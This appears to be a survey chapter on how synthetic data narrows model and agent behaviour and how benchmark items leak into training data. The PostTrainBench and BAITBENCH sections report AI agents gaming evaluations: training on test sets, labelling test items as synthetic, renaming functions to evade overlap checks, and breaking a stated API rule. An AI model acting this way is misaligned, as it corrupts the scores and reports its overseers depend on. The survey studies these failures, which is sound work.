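Synthetic data could cause distribution narrowing even if simulated users and tools behaved exactly like real ones. Distribution narrowing is a loss of variety in a model's outputs or strategies, compared with either the valid options or the model's earlier behaviour. It isn't always a fault, since much of what training removes is wrong answers, but it does harm when an agent drops a method it later needs.

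### Four causes

Variety can disappear when the teacher model writes solutions, when a filter selects among them, when the developer generates the tasks, and during reinforcement learning.

A teacher favours its likeliest outputs. Suppose it has three valid strategies for some kind of task, A, B and C, and uses them 60, 30 and 10% of the time. Developers often sample from a teacher at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even likelier. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares them:

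0.6² : 0.3² : 0.1² = 0.36 : 0.09 : 0.01

After rescaling, the shares are about 78, 20 and 2%. If a student learns these shares exactly and then teaches another student at the same temperature, the new student's shares are about 94, 6 and 0.1%. Strategy C has almost vanished, although nothing in the process tested whether it was worse.

Real samplers choose one token at a time, so these figures are exact only if a single token determines the strategy. Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. One common setting keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, which would remove C in the first round.

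Filters narrow the data further. If the original teacher uses strategies A, B and C in 60, 30 and 10% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of the attempts with A, 60% with B and 30% with C, the shares among the surviving trajectories are 72, 24 and 4%. Even a verifier that judges every attempt correctly can reduce the share of a strategy that is harder to carry out. A verifier may also misjudge unusual attempts. In SynthAgent, for example, the marking scheme comes from the teacher's own attempts, so a valid approach that the teacher never tried could score badly.

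A large set of tasks can also be generated from a few seeds. *DIVE* (2026) compares two synthetic datasets of 48,000 trajectories each, both from the same teacher. One contains 1,231 distinct sequences of tool calls and the other 25,084. Datasets can cover subjects unevenly too. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a model sort the tasks in six earlier datasets for coding and terminal agents into nine domains. A single domain accounted for between 34% and 95% of each dataset.

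Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model tries. A strategy that the model uses 2% of the time is absent from a group of 16 attempts about 70% of the time, and the update then cannot reinforce it. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the loss of variety spreads even to questions that the model has not solved, for which it gives fewer distinct answers than its base model.

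### Entropy, pass@k and reliability

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. For strategies with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and 2 to the power H is the equivalent number of equally common strategies. In the example, this number falls from about 2.5 to 1.8 after one round and 1.3 after two.

The effect on pass@k depends on which tasks each strategy solves. Suppose that 80% of the tasks in a test yield only to A and the other 20% only to C:

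| Model | Entropy (bits) | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 1.30 | 50% | 93% |
| After one round | 0.86 | 63% | 84% |
| After two rounds | 0.33 | 75% | 80% |

Suppose strategy A solves four-fifths of an agent's tasks and only strategy B solves the rest. If training on synthetic data makes the model try A more often and B almost never, pass@1 (the share of tasks solved in a single attempt) rises, while pass@10 (the share solved at least once in ten attempts) falls. A developer who tracks only pass@1 would see steady improvement.

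If A solved every task, the same narrowing would improve reliability with no downside. Pass@1 would rise from 60% to 94%, and pass@10 would stay at practically 100%. An airline, for example, wants its agent to always ask for consent before changing a flight. Narrowing is therefore desirable when the lost options were wrong, or when the remaining one works in every situation the agent will meet. The second condition is hard to confirm in advance because tools and customers change.

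Neither entropy nor pass@k alone shows whether a model has several strategies that work. A model that produces many different wrong answers has high entropy, but this variety doesn't improve its results. *TopoCurate* (2026) uses pass@k as a proxy for the variety of an agent's strategies, but an agent with one strategy that always works would have a perfect pass@k.

### Which stage of training loses variety

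Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model after every stage of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, to find where the models lose variety. Each copy answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks from school mathematics to story writing. They measured the variety of word sequences, the distance between answers in meaning, how far the answers contradicted one another, and the effective number of dissimilar answers.

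The models belong to three lineages that start from the same base model. The Think lineage fine-tunes on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct lineage starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then go through preference training and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero lineage skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The changes below are in distance of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks:

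| Lineage | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happens during fine-tuning. Instruct recovers some of that variety when it trains on the broader data, but preference training then removes much of what it recovered. The total loss is almost the same in both lineages, so the broader data affected when the loss happened much more than its final size.

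In story writing, the distance in meaning between Think's stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The model was telling much the same story in different words, so counting different words would have missed the loss of variety.

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, to see how much of the narrowing came from the removal of mistakes. About 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following formatting instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another Python test.

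On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, narrowing appears to make the model more reliable. Think solves 93% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, while every model solves 94–97% in 16 attempts. The HumanEval results show the same trade-off as the invented example, with Think scoring higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

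Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, but the answers didn't regain their variety. The narrowing therefore comes from what the models have learned, not from reasoning before each answer.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse, but their design shows only that the two vary together. The Think and Instruct datasets differ in teachers, format and subject matter, and the Instruct model starts from the Think model's weights. Isolating the effect of the number of teachers would require training the same model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and from many in another. The study also includes no lineage trained on people's answers, so it can't separate the effect of synthetic data from that of fine-tuning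 in general.

### One source or several

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) came closer to that experiment in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a public set of about 15,000 questions, with answers from Llama alone, from four models including Llama, or from people.

They then measured how predictable each fine-tuned model's answers were to the original Llama. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing among. These are the averages when the source models were similar in size to the model in training:

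| Source of the answers | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Llama alone | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one source made the answers slightly more predictable than before, while training on four made them less predictable. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because answers from Qwen or Gemma are harder for Llama to predict whether or not they are varied. Models trained on four sources also predicted unseen human answers more accurately than those trained on one and kept more variety in their wording, which is better evidence that the number of sources matters.

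Schaffelder and Gatt found little effect on variety of meaning, the kind of variety that Olmo 3 lost most. The two results may not conflict, because Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, while Schaffelder and Gatt measured variety across sentences sampled from many different questions. Most of that variety probably came from the questions themselves.

The fine-tuning also weakened the models' safety guardrails, although the data consisted of ordinary questions and answers. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the models harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. A Llama model rated the responses for harmfulness and quality, and 39.4% of those from the 8-billion-parameter models scored high on both. Of the four versions tested, the one trained on a single source produced 36.3% of these dangerous responses.

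Using data from more source models did not always help. With the 70-billion-parameter model, single-source data led to fewer dangerous responses as the source model grew from small to medium, but multi-source data led to more dangerous responses as the source models grew. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that data from several large models may give the model conflicting safety habits, but they did not test this. Training on human answers also weakened the guardrails, though the resulting harmful responses were often of lower quality and so less useful to an attacker. All of these results depend on the automatic judge, whose ratings were not checked by people.

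### Model collapse and the replies to it

Concern about narrowing grew with work on model collapse, the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model only on text from the one before. Performance declined from generation to generation as the rare cases in the original distribution, its tails, disappeared. Strategy C disappears in the same way when a student becomes the next teacher.

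Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing the real data. This could work because, in the example, C can never fall below 5% if half of each round's data always comes from the original distribution. Dohmatob and colleagues objected that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, but their language experiment used a model with only 124 million parameters and a collection of children's stories.

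Another response, from Feng and colleagues, was to verify generated data before training on it, which keeps errors from building up over successive generations. Verification alone doesn't protect rare but correct material, and a strict verifier may remove more of it.

In the largest test of a single round of training on synthetic data, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*). The synthetic data included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook-style chapters that a model had written from scratch.

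Rephrased data did not cause the degradation expected from model collapse. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss (error in predicting text) five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style data gave notably worse results on its own, but a mixture containing one-third of it overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. A plausible reason for the difference is that each rephrased text starts from a separate web page and keeps its subject matter.

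Kang and colleagues measured average prediction loss during initial training. Their results are good evidence against the claim that any synthetic data ruins a model, but much weaker evidence about post-training, where a model could lose a rare strategy for changing a flight without a visible change in average loss.

### Dependence on tool names and harnesses

An agent can also overfit to the interface it trained with. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,050 synthetic tool-use examples, mostly simple questions about places and calculations. They then tested it with altered tools. In one test, a tool with a familiar name had a description forbidding its use. In another, the tool returned an instruction to use a different tool. A third test reversed the order in which two tools had to run. In a fourth,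 a tool returned a fatal error and no alternative was available, so the correct response was to give up.

The first three columns below give the change in accuracy from the ordinary test, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of impossible tasks that the agent correctly declined.

| Model | Misleading name | Redirection | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
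| After 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| After 800 steps with altered examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The fine-tuning data contained only successful attempts in which every result confirmed the plan. When a tool redirected the fine-tuned model, it often carried on as if the call had worked. A model with a low score on the ordinary test has less accuracy to lose, so the first two rows may exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning. The fall in refusals isn't exaggerated in this way.

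A version trained by reinforcement learning coped better with misleading names and redirection. But it also failed when the order of the tools changed, and after a fatal error it often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer. Both versions still handled simple format changes well, such as `args` in place of `arguments`.

Agents depend on tool names even without such training. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with a meaningless prefix and number, agents did slightly worse on one of its three datasets and much worse on the other two. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) identifies names as the main cue by which small models choose tools. In one case from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), changing only the wording of the description of a tool named `OrganizationMembers` led the model to judge the tool unsuitable and make no call. None of these three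 comparisons isolates synthetic training data as the cause. Good names also contain useful information, so it is reasonable for agents to do somewhat worse without them.

A fine-tuned model's performance can also depend on the harness. *CoTrace* (2026) tested three versions of a model on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench problems. In a minimal harness from another developer, the base model solved 34.7% and the fine-tuned version 24.7%. In harnesses adapted to each version, the base model's score rose by only 2.6 points, to 37.3%, while the fine-tuned version's rose by 10.3 points, to 35.0%. This suggests that fine-tuning had made the model more dependent on its own harness. Much of the fine-tuned version's difficulty in the minimal harness was in submitting a solution. It submitted no code change on 155 problems there, compared with 64 in its adapted harness.

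Ivison and colleagues found much better transfer from reinforcement learning. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in a single harness and tested it in four, on an easier version of Terminal-Bench:

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
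| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

Most of the gain carried over to two of the other harnesses, but it was about half as large in Terminus-2, where the agent must send raw keystrokes to the terminal. This is strong evidence that training in one harness teaches skills that are useful in others, though the skills clearly still depended partly on the training harness.

### Whether agents lose strategies

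The evidence on variety is more limited for agents than for text generation. No study of agents follows a model through every stage of post-training as the Olmo 3 study does, and most experiments use one small model and report variety only as a secondary result.

Some studies do find a loss of variety. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that answers questions about images could call a tool to zoom in on part of a picture. During reinforcement learning, its use of the tool fell from about 20% of the time to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. The agent had lost a strategy, but it evidently performed better on that test without it.

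The board-game experiments in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) give a clearer case of unnecessary loss of variety, because several moves in a position can be equally good and a program can identify them. Fine-tuning improved accuracy but often removed more variety than that level of accuracy required. The games were small and involved no chance, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to agents that use tools.

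Other experiments found the opposite. The agents in *DIVE*, which started from its more varied dataset, used more varied tool sequences as their accuracy improved during reinforcement learning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that a tool-using agent's advantage over its base model grows with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics base models catch up when they have enough attempts. Reinforcement learning still shifted the agent towards a subset of its existing strategies, but that subset led to correct answers more often, mainly because the agent made better use of the information it found. Concentrating on fewer strategies therefore doesn't always reduce the range of tasks an agent can solve.

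### Repairs and their measured effects

Drawing tasks from more seeds is the most direct way to add variety. Zhu and colleagues generated data at seven levels of variety, partly by changing the number of seed topics. Models trained on the more varied data made better predictions on real test data, but never did as well as models trained on real data. In story writing, the more varied datasets tended to differ more from real stories, so adding variety can increase drift.

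Ivison and colleagues build each task for terminal agents from nine separate choices, including domain, required skills, persona, programming language and difficulty. The resulting tasks are spread almost evenly over nine domains. A model trained on them scored 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the same model trained on SWE-Smith, where 95% of tasks are in software engineering, scored 27.3%. The standard errors were 1.8 and 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger on the easier version of the test (65.6% against 60.2%), but the datasets also differ in difficulty and quality, so the even spread of domains may not be the reason.

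More varied problems can also speed up training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), an agent trained on a mixed set of problems kept higher entropy than one trained on mathematics alone. It passed 50% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after 150 training steps, while the mathematics-only agent took 220.

Developers can also train the model on several correct solutions to each task. In the board-game experiments, training on multiple optimal moves per position preserved some variety while accuracy stayed similar. This is easy only where a program can list the good moves. For an airline agent, someone would have to find several acceptable ways to handle the same customer and check each one.

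Another option is to reward variety directly. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes an agent that soon settled on one dominant sequence of tools, after which its accuracy stopped improving. With a reward for diversity, it kept using a wider range of tools and reached higher accuracy. A separate reward for efficiency kept it from calling tools just to collect the diversity reward.

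The altered examples in the experiment by Lv and colleagues reduce the model's dependence on a particular interface. About 30% of the training data contained renamed tools, unexpected replies or fatal errors, followed by the right response. Each type of alteration mostly helped with the matching problem. Adding only fatal errors raised correct refusals to 99.2%, but accuracy still fell by 38.9 points when tools had misleading names. Adding only renamed tools reduced that loss to 14.9 points but left correct refusals at 2.1%. The generator had no information about the specific variations in the test, but the broad types of change were similar, so a new type might still cause errors.

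Training a model on varied interfaces can work as well as a more elaborate method. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) adds a training objective that makes a model act consistently when the same task comes with different interfaces. On a test with corrupted tool and parameter names, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way tied with one that had just been trained with several interfaces, when both received neutral tool names. Developers can also change the tools instead of the model. The method in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* generates names from the tools' descriptions, in a form already familiar to the model, so scrambling the original names doesn't affect the method.

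*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, recommends many small harnesses with interchangeable parts. Commercial harnesses bundle their prompts, tools and safeguards, which makes it hard to vary one part at a time.

The measured benefits of mixing harnesses are so far small. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four harnesses. Its average success rate on SWE-bench Verified in those harnesses rose by 0.48 or 0.77 percentage points, depending on how the training compared rewards. Its success rate in a fifth harness, not used in training, did not change significantly. Success rates in the best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by 7.13 points. A stronger model might benefit more, since this one solved under 10% of the problems even in the best harness. The study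 also did not train a version in a single harness for comparison.

*Harness-S* (2026) uses a more selective method. When the agent fails in its main harness, related harnesses provide different ways to repair the attempt, and the agent learns to reproduce the successful repairs in the main harness. The paper reports that in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, this agent did better than one trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but still scored lower than in its main harness.

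## How test material gets into synthetic training data

Unlike drift and narrowing, contamination occurs only when material from a published test reaches the training data. When the data is synthetic, a model has often rewritten the test item, so the developer may not recognise it.

Take an invented item from a public airline benchmark. Ana Ruiz wants to use two $100 vouchers on booking H3T9, which covers her and her son. The airline's policy allows one voucher per booking, so the agent has to split the booking in two and apply a voucher to each part. A hidden test then checks that the database contains two bookings with one voucher each. The item could reach a training set by six routes:

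| Route | What the training data contains | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses test items as seeds | Ben Cole wants to use two $50 vouchers on a booking for himself and his wife. The solution splits the booking. | The structure of the question, and the answer |
| A model paraphrases or translates the item | Ana Ruiz's request in German, with the same booking number and solution | The question and the answer |
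| The teacher model has memorised the item | Ana Ruiz's request almost word for word, presented as a new task | The question, and often the answer |
| A public dataset already includes the item | Any of the versions above, in a file called "airline dialogues" | Whatever the dataset's makers copied |
| Training and test share an environment | Another customer wants an aisle seat. The functions, policy and database are those of the test. | The environment, and possibly the hidden test |
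| Errors on the test steer the generation | 200 new tasks in which the agent gets round a limit by splitting an order or a booking | The method that the failed item required |

### Paraphrase and translation

Developers normally know when they have used test items as seeds or asked a model to reword them, but people who check the dataset later may well miss it. They usually look for n-gram overlap, which means runs of n consecutive words that appear in both a test item and a training example. The German version of the Ruiz item shares little with the original except names and numbers, and the Ben Cole version doesn't share even those.

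Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much a model can gain from items that pass this check. They had a strong language model reword each test item, and tried again whenever the check still flagged the result. They then trained models on the reworded items. These are the scores in per cent:

| Test | Model | Before | After |
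|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |

Training on translated test material also raised scores, though by less. After training on the MMLU questions in Chinese, the same Llama model scored 80.9% on the English originals. Training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C raised CodeLlama's score to 48.2%.

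These figures are close to the largest effect that reworded test items can have, because the training data consisted only of test items, and for MMLU the models trained on it 16 times. When contamination is accidental, test items usually make up a far smaller share of the training data.

Yang and colleagues left open whether it counts as contamination when training and test problems differ only in names and numbers. GSM8K's own training and test sets contain such problems, including two puzzles about the ages of a person and two relatives. A model might learn the solution as a template and fail on anything else, but people also learn arithmetic by practising on similar problems. The Ben Cole task raises the same question, even though it is a semantic duplicate of the Ruiz item.

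### The teacher's memory

A teacher model may reproduce a test item that it saw in its own training, even when the prompt contains no test material. For example, a developer might ask for new airline tasks and get the Ruiz item among the results. The developer would notice only by comparing the outputs with the test.

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) showed that a commercial model had this kind of memory by giving it HumanEval questions cut off before the important part. One broke off at "Your task is to check if the str", so only the function's name, `is_happy`, hinted at what to check. The model supplied the missing rule, that a happy string has at least three letters and any three in a row are all different, which it could hardly have guessed from the prompt. It only partly recalled a question about uppercase vowels at even positions,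 leaving out the even positions even though the prompt had named HumanEval as the source. The paper prints only four such completions, so the experiment shows that the model remembered some items but not how many.

Models can memorize a benchmark's solutions as well as its questions. OpenAI's evaluation team, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), found that a model could reproduce a benchmark's reference solutions verbatim when given little more than a task's ID number.

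HumanEval could have entered the model's training data from many places. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for each of its questions and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They also describe a less obvious route, in which outside testers send benchmark questions to a commercial model, the provider logs them, and staff later pick samples from the logs to annotate as training data. For an agent, such a log could include the Ruiz request, the tool definitions, the policy and a complete attempt.

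*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) concludes that a teacher that can reproduce its training data exposes that data to every student trained on its outputs. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that benchmark knowledge can pass to a student even when the teacher's outputs contain no test items. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on benchmark data, then trained students on its answers to unrelated prompts, including meaningless sequences of numbers. Comparing the text of the student's training data with the test would not detect this transfer, because the two have no text in common.

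*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found a related leak in student models trained on soft labels, which are the teacher model's probabilities for every possible answer. The students learned facts the teacher had memorised, even though their own training data left those facts out. The datasets were small and artificial, and the first experiment used a teacher deliberately trained on the test, so it is unknown how much of this happens in ordinary post-training.

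### Datasets that already contain test items

A developer who downloads a public dataset also gets any test material its makers copied. Matton and colleagues looked at evol-instruct, a popular collection of about 110,000 programming prompts and model-written answers. Two of its prompts show clear signs of being rewritten from HumanEval, a benchmark of programming questions. The prompt closest to a HumanEval question about a pile of stones had the same function name and the same stones, with an extra parameter for "added difficulty". The other asked for a HumanEval function in a different programming language and kept the example numbers 7, 34 and 12.

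Other matches could be coincidences. Both evol-instruct and the Python test MBPP include an exercise on finding the perimeter of a square, as would many beginners' courses. Matton and colleagues point out that there is a limited number of short programming exercises, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying anything. The near-equivalents of test items that Spiesberger and Leech (2026) found in Olmo 3's training data could also be coincidences.

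When Matton and colleagues added the evol-instruct dataset to the fine-tuning data of a model from their company, Cohere, the model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score did not change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned. One would expect this if the model had learned more about the older tests than about programming in general from the dataset. But LBPP is also harder, so a small general improvement might not have shown up there.

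Yang and colleagues counted equivalents of test items in several public datasets, with GPT-4 deciding what counted as a match:

| Training dataset | Test | Test items with an equivalent | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% |
| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% |

An OpenAI model wrote CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples, and Yang and colleagues take the overlap between these examples and the benchmark as a sign of unintentional contamination. Their published example is weak evidence of copying, because it asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which is a standard exercise. But the effect on the benchmark could be similar whether the model reproduced the question from its training data or generated it independently.

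Developers now commonly search their data for test items. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, removed 4,187 of about nine million fine-tuning examples and warns that its filters cannot rule out all leakage. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, removed 3,272 examples from 33 datasets. It also shows that not every match is contamination, since verses from the Quran appear in both the benchmarks and thousands of documents. The most common shared passage matched 11,485 documents. The same problem arises in agent data when training records and tests quote the same airline policy.

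Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that developers can hardly guarantee that no variant of a test item has entered the data after repeated rounds of web crawling, distillation and synthesis. Each round can also remove the evidence of where an example came from. Someone who finds the Ben Cole task in a public collection has no record that it began as the Ana Ruiz task.

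### Shared environments and feedback from the test

Training data can copy parts of an agent benchmark other than its questions and answers. In the aisle-seat example, the agent practises with the test's functions and policy but never sees the Ruiz request. The developer will normally know that the training and test environments are the same. NVIDIA, for example, chose to give its financial agent the same tools in training and evaluation.

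The developer may not know everything the environment contains. The airline database could include Ana Ruiz's booking, and the folder with the tools could include the hidden test. A later version of a repository usually contains the fix for an earlier bug, so a training task built from that version can reveal the answer to a test item about the bug, even if the task asks for something else.

Test results can also influence training even when no test text enters the training data. If an agent fails a test item about splitting a booking, the developer can generate hundreds of similar tasks, and a search for overlapping text would probably find nothing. Matton and colleagues describe a milder version, in which a developer saves several versions of a model during training and releases the one with the best HumanEval score. After enough selection, the score is no longer an independent measure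 of the model.

### PostTrainBench

Most evidence about these routes comes from finished datasets, which don't show the intermediate steps. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) could inspect those steps in *POSTTRAINBENCH* because AI agents did the post-training and left their code behind.

Each agent received a base model with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single graphics processor. Its task was to raise the model's score on that benchmark by any method. The four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times. The benchmarks included HumanEval, BFCL, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

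The rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test questions or answers, changing the evaluation code, and starting from any model other than the one supplied. The agents could run the evaluation any number of times. The coding model GPT-5.1 Codex then checked the code from each run for breaches. If it found one, the run received the untrained model's score.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. In an extended evaluation, the audit flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these flags in 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. If each of those eight flags came from a different run, two-thirds of its HumanEval runs were contaminated. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had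 none. The agents' counts aren't directly comparable, because some agents, including Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted each combination only once.

Rank and colleagues describe four patterns, and the rules fit some better than others:

| Pattern | Example | Status under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the test set | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times. | Clear breach |
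| Embedding test questions in "synthetic" data | Kimi K2.5 put HumanEval problems in its training script and called them synthetic examples. | Clear breach |
| Using an intermediate dataset | Opus 4.6 trained on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, which includes problems derived from HumanEval. | Breach under the judge's instructions, less clear under the agent's |
| Generating data from test results or marking criteria | Opus 4.6 wrote examples to match the BFCL items its model had failed. Kimi K2.5 wrote examples to fit HealthBench's themes and criteria. | Disputable |

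The uncertainty about intermediate datasets arises because the agents and the judge received different instructions. The agents' rules prohibited using the benchmark's test data. The judge's rules also prohibited datasets that overlapped with the benchmark and datasets whose overlap was unclear. An agent could therefore break the judge's rule by downloading a popular dataset without checking its contents.

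Generating data from test failures is harder to classify. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination, and the test determines what the model practises. But the judge's instructions allowed agents to look at the questions and train on similar data, as long as it didn't overlap with them. Whether the BFCL examples broke the rules depends on how closely they resembled the failed items. The HealthBench case is closer to a breach, because the marking criteria describe what a good answer contains. Rank and colleagues don't say how many of the 23 flags belong to each pattern, so the number of undisputed breaches is unclear.

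They acknowledge that the judge may have missed some contamination and flagged some clean runs. They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the best agent had the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, so the evidence for this is weak.

### Mistakes and deliberate copying

Matton and colleagues note that training on test data makes a score less trustworthy whether or not anyone intended to do it. Intent still matters for prevention, because better labels can stop accidental use of test data but not deliberate copying.

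In PostTrainBench, one agent appears to have trained on test data by mistake. The public copy of BFCL has a subset called "train" that holds the test items. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it in runs with three of the four base models, and PostTrainBench reports that the agent often failed to recognise what the subset was. The same agent raised Gemma 3 4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. The judge decided that this run was clean, and the result is reliable only if that decision was correct.

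Human developers have made the same mistake. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the developers of the model Soofi S built a dataset of paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the whole test is labelled "train" in its public copy. The pipeline selected data by label, so it paraphrased the test questions, translated them into German and added them to the last phase of the model's initial training.

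The developers had tracked the model's scores during this phase and seen nothing unusual. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points. Outsiders found the test items by reading the dataset, which they could do only because the developers had published it. The developers now check each dataset against its original publication, which addresses the cause. They also search for n-gram overlap, but that would probably miss many paraphrased or translated items.

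In other PostTrainBench cases, the agent can't have been mistaken about what the data was. MiniMax M2.5 wrote in its code that it was repeating the data to overfit to GPQA. Opus 4.6 labelled two training examples as exact BFCL samples. In another run, it added `_custom` to the names of HumanEval functions and left the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. The renamed functions would get past a simple search for function names, such as the one its predecessor, Opus 4.5, wrote to keep HumanEval problems out of its own training data.

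The agents had noted the rule against using test data but may later have lost track of it. In a separate incident, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data, then used it for that purpose more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the model's context by then.

Stating a rule more explicitly may not help much either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Agents cheated in 60.2% of runs with the basic prompt and 54.0% with an explicit rule added. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but no other agent's rate changed by more than nine points. A developer who has an agent prepare training data therefore has to inspect the data itself, because a file the agent has labelled synthetic may contain test items.

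## What copied and reworded test items do to scores

Finding a test item in a training set does not show how much the item raised the score. The large gains in Yang and colleagues' experiment came from training only on reworded test items. In ordinary training, the effect depends on how many copies there are, how closely they match the test, what the model learns afterwards and how long its answers must be.

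### Semantic duplicates and shallow generalization

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines "soft contamination" as training on semantic duplicates of test items. It counts a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a harder problem that contains the test item also qualifies. A request to use three vouchers on a booking for three people would therefore be a semantic duplicate of the invented Ruiz item, which involves two. An exact duplicate contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting.

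Earlier researchers mostly studied whether training on a duplicate of a test item helps a model with that item. Spiesberger and colleagues also study whether it helps with the rest of the benchmark. Suppose an airline test has 50 tasks and a model trains on reworded versions of 25 of them. If the model also improves on the other 25, but not on a control benchmark (a different airline test of the same ability), its generalization is shallow. Shallow generalization matters because developers often treat unseen items as a fair test of what a model has learned.

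### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's public training data for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (468 competitive programming problems), MuSR (250 murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (1,000 logic-grid puzzles). They searched a 1% sample of the text from the initial training and all the data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning of the Instruct model.

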